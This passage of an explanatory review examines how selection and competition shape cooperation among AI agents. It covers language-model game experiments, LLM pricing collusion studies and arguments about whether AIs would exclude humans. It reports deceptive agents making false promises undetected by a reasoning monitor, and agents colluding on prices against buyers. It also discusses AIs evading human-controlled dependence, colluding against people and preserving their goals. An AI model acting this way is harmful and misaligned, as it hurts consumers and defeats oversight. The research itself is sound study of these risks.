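If only one agent remained, natural selection between agents would stop. Lewontin's conditions require a population whose members differ, and in Price's equation the variance would be zero. With no partners, the agent would gain nothing from honesty or kindness, but selection would not remove these traits either. The agent would also have a reason to keep its goals, since changing them would make it less likely to achieve the original ones. Competition could therefore shape its values only before the last merger, through the founders' goals and bargaining power. If the founders gave no weight to people, later competition could not correct this.

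Selection could start again if the agent broke up. Millidge warns of "mind cancer", in which parts of a super-mind begin to reproduce for their own benefit. Distance could also divide the agent, because light takes minutes to cross a structure built around a star and years to reach the nearest other stars. A mind that expanded that far would have to send out successors and rely on them to keep its goals. Millidge also suggests that AIs might behave like slime moulds, joining for a time and then separating. If any of these splits produced agents with different goals, they would again have to bargain, cooperate or fight.

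## Experiments with populations of language models

Theories of cooperation describe agents that follow simple rules. Language models are harder to predict, because their behaviour depends on the text they learned from, the further training their developers gave them and the wording of each prompt. Since 2024, several research groups have had language-model agents play the games in these theories, then copied the more successful agents or simulated the effect of copying them. These experiments test whether the conditions that favour cooperation in theory also favour it among real AI agents, and offer some evidence on whether competition changes what agents value.

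### Four ways to make cooperation pay

The widest comparison comes from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*. They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, the small Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. They instructed every model to maximise its own points. The models played four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can give up 1 point to give the other player 2
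- a public goods game, in which each point a player contributes gives half a point to each of three players
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from 2 to 5, both receive the lower price, and the player who named it takes 2 more from the other.

When the models played each game only once, all but GPT-4o defected nearly all the time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in every game except the public goods game.

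Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that can make cooperation advantageous. With repetition, the same players had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, players changed partners every round and could see each partner's recent record.

Under mediation, players could let a third party choose their move. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, for example, a mediator could choose to help when both players delegate and refuse when only one does. A player whose partner has delegated earns 2 by delegating too, and at most 0 by acting alone.

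Under contracts, players could agree to payments that depended on their actions. Suppose anyone who refuses to help must pay the other player 1.5. If the other player helps, helping earns 2 and refusing earns 1.5. If the other player refuses, helping earns 0.5 and refusing earns 0. Each player therefore does better by helping, whatever the other does. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

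In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after 1,000 steps of the replicator dynamics, starting from equal shares of the six models.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation (partner's own record) | 0.32 | Not calculated |
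| Reputation (also the records of earlier partners) | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation, although universal defection is also an equilibrium. In practice, reputation did worst. The models usually defected against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. A good record therefore brought little reward. The leading eight norms depend on knowing whom a partner helped or refused, but giving the models this information did not make them more cooperative.

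The simulation changed only how common each model was, so the near-perfect scores after selection do not mean that any model learned to cooperate. Under mediation and contracts, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B earned the least after selection. Both often failed to delegate to the mediator that the players had chosen, and GPT-4o sometimes identified the best action and then picked at random to "stay unpredictable". As such models became rare, the others played more often with partners that cooperated reliably.

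Selection also removed GPT-4o when there was no mechanism, but in that case because it cooperated too much. In both settings, selection favoured models that earned points well, and the mechanism determined whether earning points required cooperation.

The reasons the models gave fit this interpretation. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check the models' written reasoning for 15 kinds of justification. The most common were maximising one's own payoff and finding an equilibrium. Dislike of inequality and respect for social norms almost never appeared. Since the models had been told to maximise their own points, their reasoning is little evidence of what they would value without that instruction. But it suggests that a population can cooperate almost completely without its members expressing any concern for one another.

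### Selection or biased rewriting

*CoopEval* could not produce new strategies, because selection only chose among existing models. Agents wrote new strategies in an earlier experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024). Groups of 12 agents played a game in which a recipient gets twice what a donor gives up. Each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy before playing. Donors could see how much the recipient had given its last partner, and no two agents met twice, so any cooperation had to come from reputation. After 12 rounds the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran this for ten generations, five times with each of three models.

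With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew in three of the five runs. It changed little overall with Gemini 1.5 Flash and declined in every run with GPT-4o. Average donations started at 50 to 54 per cent of the donor's resources in the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, and at 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggested that cooperation may need to start above some threshold to grow, as it does in theory when reciprocators meet at random, though five runs are too few to establish this.

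The strategies also became more elaborate. One Claude agent in the first generation planned to start by giving 40 per cent, while one in the tenth planned to start with 62 per cent and give less to recipients that had been ungenerous to others.

Two processes could have produced this change. Generous agents might have done well under the group's norms and passed on their strategies. Or Claude might tend to write a slightly more generous strategy whenever it is asked to modify an old one, in which case donations would rise even if survival were random. In the most successful Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that they had not ruled out such a bias, and Pilgrim and colleagues later made the same criticism.

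Pilgrim and colleagues designed their simulated market to separate the two processes. In it, successful agents' prompts spread in reworded form. Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent when the market fined wrong answers and fell to 10 per cent when it charged for tokens. The researchers ran each market and a neutral condition without payments ten times. In each round of the neutral condition, reworded copies of randomly chosen prompts replaced two randomly chosen agents.

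Accuracy still rose in the neutral condition, from 38 to 67 per cent. The rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording alone may have improved the prompts, perhaps because the model tended to add more detailed instructions. If so, rewording could account for up to about half of the improvement in the market that fined wrong answers, though probably less, because the neutral condition replaced agents more than twice as often. Selection explains why accuracy ended at 94 per cent in that market and 10 per cent in the other, since both results differed significantly from the neutral condition.

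The fall to 10 per cent is an example of correlated traits, which change together because they share a cause. Across 1,751 agents, those that wrote more tokens answered more accurately (a correlation of 0.82). The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, so it came from the language model, not the market. Charging for tokens favoured prompts with instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". In each of eight of this market's ten runs, all the agents at the end descended from a single founder.

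These agents never interacted with one another, so the experiment does not test cooperation directly. But cooperation could also change as a side effect of selection for something else, so experiments on cooperation need a neutral condition and a check on which other traits changed.

### Pairs and larger groups

The results of studies of newer models seem to conflict on whether selection favours cooperation. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a long repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each simulated population began with four agents of each attitude. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to spread their attitude, and a run ended when all the agents had the same attitude.

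Zúñiga Bolívar tested each model with three styles of prompt. Cooperation was the most common outcome in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. Aggressive agents took over in 2 to 27 per cent of runs, compared with the 33 per cent or so expected if attitudes had made no difference.

Errors reduced this advantage. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of coming out wrong, aggressive agents took over more often in all twelve combinations. When they also made up eight of the twelve agents at the start, they took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs.

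Larger groups produced a much worse outcome. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instructed three models to write strategies that were either collective, putting the group first, or selfish. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of users whose agents earned more. The agents played three games, in groups of four or 64. Welfare in the table runs from 0 per cent for the lowest possible total payoff to 100 per cent for the highest.

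| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Using a shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, each unit an agent contributes becomes two units, which the whole group shares. In a group of four, the agent gets back half a unit, for a net loss of 0.5. In a group of 64, it gets back about 0.03, for a net loss of about 0.97. Willis and colleagues also cite group selection, since small groups are more likely to consist entirely of collective agents by chance.

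The two studies are compatible. A reciprocator in a pair can stop helping a partner that cheats, but agents in the groups that Willis and colleagues studied saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round. An agent that stopped cooperating in response to a free rider would have hurt everyone in the group.

An experiment on communication shows the same contrast with a single model. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) gave copies of Google's Gemma 3 neutral, benevolent or deceptive instructions. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with occasional errors, messages let honest agents explain a mistake and resume cooperating. The researchers put the measured payoffs into the replicator dynamics and repeated the calculation with resampled data. Without messages, a population of neutral agents was the most likely to be stable.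 With messages, benevolent agents took over in 70 per cent of the samples and deceptive ones died out.

Messages had the opposite effect in a four-player game in which agents could either harvest apples or clean up pollution that reduced the supply. A lone deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.8 apples a round without messages and 7.1 with them, while each benevolent agent's harvest fell from 2.1 to 1.4. The deceptive agents promised to clean in 43 per cent of the rounds in which they harvested. The others could not keep a liar away from the apples, so it continued to benefit from their cleaning. Communication therefore helped honest agents only when they could withhold cooperation from a particular liar.

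In the prisoner's dilemma, a simple classifier given the deceptive agents' private reasoning did no better than chance at telling whether an agent intended to keep its promise, though the estimate was imprecise. The self-interested reasons that Tewolde and colleagues collected may likewise not fully explain how the models reached their decisions.

### Cooperation that was present before selection

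A model may cooperate in these experiments because of what it learned before they began. Huynh and colleagues tested this in their shared-fund game, in which a simulated disaster can destroy the savings of a group that contributes too little. In some games the risk of disaster was zero, so contributing reduced an agent's own payoff and helped nobody. Four of the five models contributed anyway, and three of these gave about half of their starting 40 units.

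The researchers then added an instruction that only the agent's own final cash payoff mattered. The table gives the average contribution at zero risk, with otherwise identical neutral wording.

| Model | No goal stated | Own payoff stated as the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

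Most of the models apparently tended to contribute, but one sentence could override that tendency. This helps to explain why the models in *CoopEval*, whose prompts told them to maximise their own points, defected so consistently. The same model can therefore look cooperative in one study and selfish in another.

Most of the models contributed nearly the same amount at every risk above zero. Human groups in an earlier version of the game reached the target in half their games when the risk was 90 per cent and in none when it was 10 per cent. Three of the models could usually identify which choice had the higher expected payoff at a given risk, but this made almost no difference to their contributions.

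Selection in the experiment cannot explain this habit, because Huynh and colleagues used unmodified commercial models and measured their contributions before simulating any copying. The habit could come from human writing, in which an equal split is often the obvious solution, or from the later training that makes models helpful. Zúñiga Bolívar suggested that training against uncooperative behaviour might explain the success of cooperative strategies, but could not rule out the influence of the texts that models learn from. None of these studies compared the same model before and after the later training, so they cannot separate the two sources.

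Selection can weaken such habits as well as spread them. Huynh and colleagues simulated selection within a single group, which favoured the lowest contributor. Groups facing a 90 per cent risk of disaster then reached the target 47 per cent of the time, whereas they would have reached it 76 per cent of the time with a model picked at random.

### How much depends on the model, prompt and payoffs

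The ranking of companies by how cooperative their models are varies between experiments. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the least cooperative model in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, while its GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative in Zúñiga Bolívar's. The experiments also used different games, so the change may not be a trend.

*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), a second study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tested models from four Chinese laboratories. When populations started with equal numbers of each attitude and the simplest prompt was used, aggressive agents took over in 1 per cent of runs with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 9 per cent with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average for the Chinese models was 5 per cent, the same as for the Western models in the first study. The differences between laboratories were therefore larger than the average difference between Chinese and Western models.

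The method for turning written strategies into code also affected the result. Cooperation was the most common outcome in six of the 12 combinations of Chinese model and prompt style. When a different model translated about a tenth of the strategies into code, that number rose to nine. Many of the original results were close to a tie between cooperative and neutral agents, so small changes were enough to reverse them. The low success rate of aggressive agents hardly changed.

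The scale of the payoffs can affect how much language models cooperate, even though multiplying every payoff by the same positive constant leaves the incentives unchanged. In the replicator dynamics, such scaling affects only the speed of change. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested five models in 10,000 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation changed substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models, and the effect depended on the language of the prompt.

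The researchers also told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. When every payoff shown was 1 or less, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told they were cooperative. An experiment that selects between "selfish" and "cooperative" agents may therefore be selecting between labels whose effects depend on how it presents the game.

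Two findings are more consistent, appearing with models from several companies, and both match the theory. Agents do better by cooperating when their partners can respond to them individually or when an outside arrangement enforces a deal, and anonymous free riding in large groups is much harder to prevent. A model's cooperation rate in one game is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

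### What the agents inherit

What selection could change in these studies depends on what differed between the agents and what the successful ones passed on.

| Study | What varies | What successful agents pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | One-sentence strategies | Strategy text, which new agents rewrite |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompts | A reworded prompt |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Choice of model | The same model |
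| Huynh and colleagues | Choice of model | The same model |
| Willis and colleagues | Choice of model and a collective or selfish instruction | The same model and instruction, with a newly drawn strategy |
| Zúñiga Bolívar, both studies | Aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude | The same attitude |
| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | Neutral, benevolent or deceptive instructions | The same instructions |

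Most of these experiments could change only how common each existing model or instruction was. If benevolent agents take over, they do so because someone wrote a benevolent instruction that earned more than the alternatives. Tirapongprasert and colleagues say the next step for research is to let such personas emerge through selection.

The experiments by Vallinder and Hughes and by Pilgrim and colleagues let new instructions appear, but the same language model wrote and followed all the instructions in a run, and its weights never changed. A strategy that mentions forgiveness works only because the model already knows from human writing what forgiveness involves. The prompts in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment also told every agent, in every generation, to finish with as many units as possible. Even the most generous strategies were therefore ways of pursuing that goal, and the experiment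 could not show whether an agent had come to value generosity for its own sake.

A stronger test would apply selection to the models' weights, starting with agents that have no instruction to cooperate and no habit of contributing when it helps nobody. It would include a control condition in which survival is random, to measure what changes without selection. Researchers would then check whether the agents still helped when the recipient could never repay them and no other agent would find out.

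## Pricing agents and other cooperation at the expense of outsiders

Most of the games in these experiments affected only their players, so more cooperation usually meant a better result for everyone involved. In real markets, agents can cooperate in ways that harm other people. Sellers that all keep their prices high are cooperating, because each gives up the extra sales it could win by undercutting the rest, but their customers pay more as a result. Economists call this collusion, and they were testing AI pricing programs for it before language models could set prices.

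### Why high prices are a form of cooperation

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to make. If every seller maximized only its own profit in the current round, they would all charge about 1.33 and earn 0.08 each. If they all charged 2.05, the price a monopolist would choose, each would earn 0.20. But a seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34 and leave each rival with 0.08. As in the donation game, each seller can gain by undercutting the others, but they are all worse off if they all do it.

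Consumer surplus, the value that buyers get from their purchases beyond what they pay, falls from 1.02 per round at the competitive price to 0.36 at the monopoly price. The buyers' loss of 0.66 is larger than the sellers' combined gain of 0.48 because almost a quarter of the buyers stop buying.

### The first experiments

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues studied Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error which action works best in each situation. Two programs repeatedly chose among 15 prices and could see the prices from the previous round. They started with no knowledge of the market, could not exchange messages and had no instruction to collude. Their profits still ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

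Calvano and colleagues pointed out that high prices do not prove collusion, because sellers might have failed to notice that undercutting is profitable. Collusion also requires sellers to punish a rival that cuts its price. These programs punished price cuts by charging low prices for a limited time, then gradually returned to high ones. They colluded more when future rounds counted for more, as the theory of direct reciprocity predicts. The extra profit was over 80 per cent of the maximum when each round counted for 95 per cent as much as the one before, and 16 per cent when it counted for 35 per cent as much.

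Earlier pricing programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a price, which made it doubtful that companies would use them. Language models removed that obstacle. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told two agents in ordinary language to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a program. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and profits came close to the monopoly level when the prompt repeated that long-run profit was the goal. When the prompt mentioned selling more by lowering the price, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

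The agents responded to a rival's low price by setting low prices too, and this response faded over several rounds. They often mentioned avoiding a price war in their written reasoning. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with ones advising against price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. A later version of the study found similar pricing with GPT-5.2.

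### Newer experiments with language models

Lee tested the cheapest models from four companies, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each combination of sellers. In the table, 0 per cent is the competitive profit and 100 per cent is the monopoly profit.

| Sellers | Average price | Extra profit captured | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.33 | 0% | 1.02 |
| One of each model | 1.41 | 2% | 0.98 |
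| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 0.86 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 0.50 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 0.35 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0.29 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 2.05 | 100% | 0.36 |

The GPT agents' prices drifted so high that the agents lost customers and earned less than they would have by competing. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price froze at 3.00, which left each seller with less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although it was bad for both sellers and buyers.

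Punishment was weaker than in the earlier studies. In the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude agents responded to about half of new undercuts by cutting their own price. After that they did so only about a fifth of the time, so the high prices seem to have lasted partly through inertia. Weak punishment also let less cooperative sellers profit. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, the DeepSeek agents charged about six cents less on average and earned considerably more. Some of this pricing may not be collusion by the stricter definition, but buyers pay the same prices either way.

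Prices also depend on what the agents can see. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated two sellers of identical products, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most older learning programs eventually compete prices down almost to cost in this market. Language-model agents that saw all recent prices and chose a new one every round left consumers with 15 per cent of the available surplus. These agents often wrote in their notes that undercutting the rival might lead it to charge less in future, and they sometimes passed up a profitable undercut for that reason. Consumers kept 95 per cent of the surplus when the agents saw only summaries of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds.

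Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that differences between sellers can also undermine collusion. They used DeepSeek-R1 and varied how far ahead they instructed the agents to look.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
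| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A short-sighted seller has little reason to give up profit now to punish a rival, so a patient seller has less reason to keep its price high. Adding sellers did not always protect buyers, however. Three sellers charged more than two did, and Lee's four Claude agents captured most of the monopoly profit. Whether agents collude can also depend on where they start. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) reports that agents with a prompt much like Fish and colleagues' did not collude from most starting positions.

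Unlike these experiments, *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) changed the agents' instructions in response to profit. Two GPT-5.2 agents traded in four simulated markets, and a language model then studied the results and rewrote the strategic advice that both agents received. After three rewrites, total profit had barely changed, but prices were steadier and each agent's profit was closer to the monopoly level. The final advice was to keep a stable discount relative to competitors and avoid charging the same price. It also worked in new markets. But Tian gave both sellers the same advice and asked the rewriting model to improve total profit, which rival companies would not normally do. Tian also did not test how the agents would respond to a seller that broke this pricing pattern.

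### The donation game with an outsider

The donation game shows why selection does not prevent this kind of harm. Suppose each act of help between two partners also harms an outsider by h = 5. With b = 3 and c = 1, each act gains the partners 2 in total and loses the outsider 5, so total welfare falls by 3.

The condition for stable cooperation between tit-for-tat players is still w > c/b, because the outsider's loss, h, is not part of either partner's payoff. At w = 0.9, the partners help each other for ten rounds on average, or 20 acts of help in total. Together they gain 40, while the outsider loses 100.

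The conditions for reputation, kinship and group selection do not contain h either. Whenever h is greater than b − c, anything that makes cooperation more stable also makes the overall result worse. Collusion at the monopoly price in Lee's market is a milder case, where buyers lose about 1.4 times what sellers gain.

Selection would also work against an agent that refused to take part for the outsider's sake, because it would earn nothing while the agents around it earned 2 a round. Agents can do well while destroying the outsider's welfare because it has no price, just as accuracy had none in the market where Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents only for tokens.

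### Whether AIs would leave people out

Buyers still have some influence over sellers because they can decline to buy. People would have less influence over AIs that no longer needed their money or work. Hendrycks reviewed the main explanations of cooperation in nature and argued that each would lead AIs to cooperate with one another but not with people.

Reciprocity benefits an agent only while the other side has something to give. Hendrycks thinks that AIs about as capable as people might gain from working with them, but that far more capable AIs would gain little. He compares this to the way people often cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens. Kinship would make AIs favour other AIs, with which they have much more in common. He points out that people are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and would not want AIs to treat them as people treat cows. Group selection would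 favour groups of people and AIs only if including people made them more effective than groups of AIs alone, and it can also make groups hostile to one another.

The argument follows from the conditions for each mechanism if people have little to offer and no control over which AIs spread. As long as people decide which AIs to copy, an AI's fitness depends partly on how it treats them, even if it has no use for their work.

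### What the weak can offer the strong

People disagree about whether humans would have anything to offer powerful AIs. Those who expect such AIs to ignore humanity sometimes point out that humans do not trade with ants. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, replied in the essay *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023) that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning narrow crevices and chasing other insects away from crops. The main obstacle is that people cannot communicate with ants well enough to make a deal, whereas people and AIs can already talk to each other.

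Honey hunters in parts of Africa, for example, communicate with a wild bird, the greater honeyguide. They call to the bird, and it leads them to bees' nests and eats the wax they leave behind.

Someone who is worse at every task can still have something to trade, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or inspect 50 machines, while a person can write one report or inspect five machines. If the AI inspected five machines itself, it would write ten fewer reports. If it instead gives the person five reports to inspect them, it comes out five reports ahead, and the person gets five reports instead of one.

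But trade may not be the stronger side's best option. If the land and electricity that support the person for that hour would let the AI write 20 more reports, the AI would gain more by taking those resources than by trading, unless something stopped it. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that the weaker side can earn enough to live on. The number of farm horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960 because tractors did the work more cheaply, even though horses could still pull ploughs.

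### How people have treated other animals

The closest historical test of how a powerful group behaves towards beings that cannot bargain with it is how people have treated animals, and much of that treatment has been bad. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, and many of these animals spend their lives in crowded sheds. Being useful has not protected them, because a hen cannot withhold her eggs until conditions improve, and so a farmer only has to provide what keeps her productive.

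Legal protection for animals has nevertheless grown. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, an international moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in the 1980s, and the European Union banned the barren battery cage for hens from 2012. These changes happened because some people cared about animals and persuaded others to act. The animals could not repay anyone, so reciprocity does not explain all human treatment of the weak.

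This is only modest grounds for optimism. The number of animals on intensive farms grew enormously while these protections spread. The progress also depended on human sympathy, which AIs might not have. On the other hand, people, unlike farm animals, can negotiate, keep agreements and organise, and they have a say in how the first powerful AIs turn out.

### How outsiders could gain leverage

People control most of the computers, money and legal authority that AIs depend on today, so they can offer large rewards and impose large penalties. Hendrycks considered extending this control by making AIs' ability to reproduce depend on people. He compared this dependence to that of algae in coral reefs, which pass as much as 90 per cent of the material they produce to the corals that shelter them. But he expected evolution to favour AIs that found a way around the dependence. If AIs could foresee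 when human control would end, they would also have less reason to cooperate beforehand, as in a repeated game with a known last round. Temporary control would therefore help most if people used it to set up protections that could outlast it.

One such protection might be a coalition whose stronger members defend weaker ones to keep themselves safe. Suppose three agents have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, and any group that is stronger than everyone else combined can rob the others. If the two strongest robbed the weakest, the agent with strength 5 could then rob the agent with strength 4, who therefore does better to defend the weakest. In each of the other two possible pairs, the weaker member has the same reason not to join in.

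This protection does not extend to a person with a strength of 1. The three agents can rob the person together and remain just as safe from one another. They would have a selfish reason to refrain only if the robbery set a precedent that endangered them. If an agent would gain 1 from the robbery but raise its own chance of later losing 20 by ten percentage points, its expected loss of 2 would outweigh the gain, and it should leave the person alone. AIs might take this risk seriously because newer models could soon overtake them, but they could also agree on a rule that protected only AIs.

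Hendrycks proposed a coalition of AIs and people that would stop any member from dominating the rest. He warned that the coalition would fail against an AI stronger than all the others combined, and that its AI members might collude against people.

Institutions can give outsiders leverage more directly, by making harmful cooperation unprofitable. If a regulator fines agents an average of p for each act of help that harms an outsider, the condition for stable cooperation becomes

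w > (c + p)/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, an average fine of 2 raises the threshold to 1, so cooperation cannot last however likely the partners are to meet again. The fine only has to cancel the partners' gain of 2, even though the outsider loses 5. If the regulator detects one act in four, each fine must be 8.

This is hard to apply to pricing agents because, as Calvano and colleagues note, competition law typically targets explicit agreements, and these agents can raise prices without one. It is also hard to decide whom to fine. In Lee's mixed markets, for example, Gemini pushed prices up but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that followed it.

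In one experiment, Lee, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found that outside enforcement reduced collusion among language-model agents, while a ban written into their prompts did not. The evidence on prompts is mixed, however, since Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion.

A regulator could also limit what pricing agents know about their rivals. In one simulated market, Bichler and colleagues roughly halved how far prices rose above the competitive level by hiding the rival's price. But hiding prices does not always protect buyers. In another market, an agent that could not see its rival's high price learned from its own sales that it could charge more too.

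Buyers can call for such rules because they are also voters. Animals and future people cannot, so institutions will protect them only if someone with power acts on their behalf.

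## Whether selection produces care for others or only useful behaviour

Powerful agents are more likely to protect beings that can't help or harm them if they care about those beings. Competition could make AI agents cooperate without making them care about others, because an agent can help others while being indifferent to what happens to them.

### Two senses of altruism

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson distinguished two meanings of "altruism" in their 1998 book *Unto Others*. Evolutionary altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's, whatever the motive. Psychological altruism means wanting another's good for its own sake, and either kind can occur without the other.

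| | Wants the other's good for its own sake | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the actor's fitness | Someone forgoes having children to look after orphans | A honeybee stings an intruder and dies |
| Does not lower it | A parent feeds a much-loved child | A shopkeeper gives correct change to keep customers |

Cooperation sustained by repeated meetings or reputation is usually not evolutionary altruism, because helpers earn more than cheats in the long run. It may still involve psychological altruism. A person who is fond of a partner and a person who expects help in return can make the same moves and earn the same payoffs, and in that case selection favours neither motive.

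A motive can affect fitness in three ways. It may use up resources, it may change behaviour in some situation that agents meet, or partners may detect it and respond, as in the models with visible preferences. The arguments that selection favours real care rely on one or more of these effects.

### Why selection might favour real care

Sober and Wilson argued that care is a more reliable guide to behaviour than self-interest. They compared a parent who wants her child to do well with one who wants only pleasure and freedom from pain. The pleasure-seeking parent also looks after her child, but only when the child's distress upsets her enough to act. If each parent notices trouble 90 per cent of the time, and the pleasure-seeker is upset enough to act 90 per cent of those times, the caring parent helps in 90 per cent of cases and the pleasure-seeker in 81 per cent. The pleasure-seeker might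 also find an easier way to feel better, such as leaving the room. Sober and Wilson concluded that evolution probably gave people both kinds of motive.

The philosopher Stephen Stich objected in 2007 that parents who help their children only to feel good could be just as dependable as parents who care about their children for the children's sake. Evolution could, for instance, have given them an unshakeable belief that helping their children is the way to feel good. Reliability alone therefore does not show which kind of parent evolved.

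Care may also need less thought than self-interest. Millidge argues that people have limited capacity for computation, and that moral rules save them from calculating when cheating would benefit them. Millidge adds that people acquire most of their values from their culture, and that each generation states them more abstractly. Language models learn from the same culture, so Millidge expects them to understand these values very well. But a model can understand and describe kindness without being kind.

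The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions help people by making their promises credible. Suppose two people could run a profitable business together, but each could steal from it without getting caught. If both care only about their own gain, each expects the other to steal and the business never starts. If both would feel too guilty to steal, and each can tell this about the other, they can start the business. Emotions make threats credible in the same way. In one of Frank's examples, a man would have to give up $300 in earnings to recover a stolen $200 briefcase. A thief who knows that the man will be too angry to care about the $300 leaves the briefcase alone.

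The advantage depends on how easily others can recognise the emotion. Frank modelled a population in which checking a partner's character takes effort. In a version with the donation game (b = 3, c = 1), checking lowers an honest agent's payoff by 0.3 but lets honest agents deal only with one another, which leaves each with 1.7. Honest agents that don't check get 3x − 1, where x is the share of honest agents. The two payoffs are equal when x is 0.9. Above that share, honest agents stop checking and cheats spread. Below it, they check and the cheats get nothing. The population therefore settles at about 90 per cent honest agents, or 99 per cent if checking lowers the payoff by only 0.03.

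People have some ability to recognise honesty. In a 1993 experiment by Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, students who had talked together for half an hour predicted better than chance whether the others would cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

Partners may also prefer agents that do not calculate what they would gain by cheating. In *Cooperate without looking* (2015), Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak modelled an agent that can check this gain before deciding whether to cooperate. Suppose cooperation earns the agent and its partner 1 each per round, and the relationship would last ten rounds on average. If the agent cheats, the partner loses 20 and the relationship ends. Cheating would earn the agent 5 in 90% of rounds and 50 in the other 10%.

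An agent that looks will cheat when it sees the 50, because the relationship is worth only 10. Its partner can therefore expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 per round and is better off leaving. An agent that never looks expects 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5 from cheating, which is less than 10, so it always cooperates. If partners can see who looks, they will stay only with agents that don't.

These two models show why it helps an agent to have a disposition that others can recognise, but that disposition need not be concern for the partner. An agent that could not break its own rules would be as trustworthy as one that felt guilt, and an agent might refrain from looking only because looking drives partners away.

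### An agent that values its partners' payoffs

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, put something closer to care into an evolutionary model. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, tries to infer what other agents value from how they behave. It then chooses the action that maximises

own payoff + B × partner's payoff

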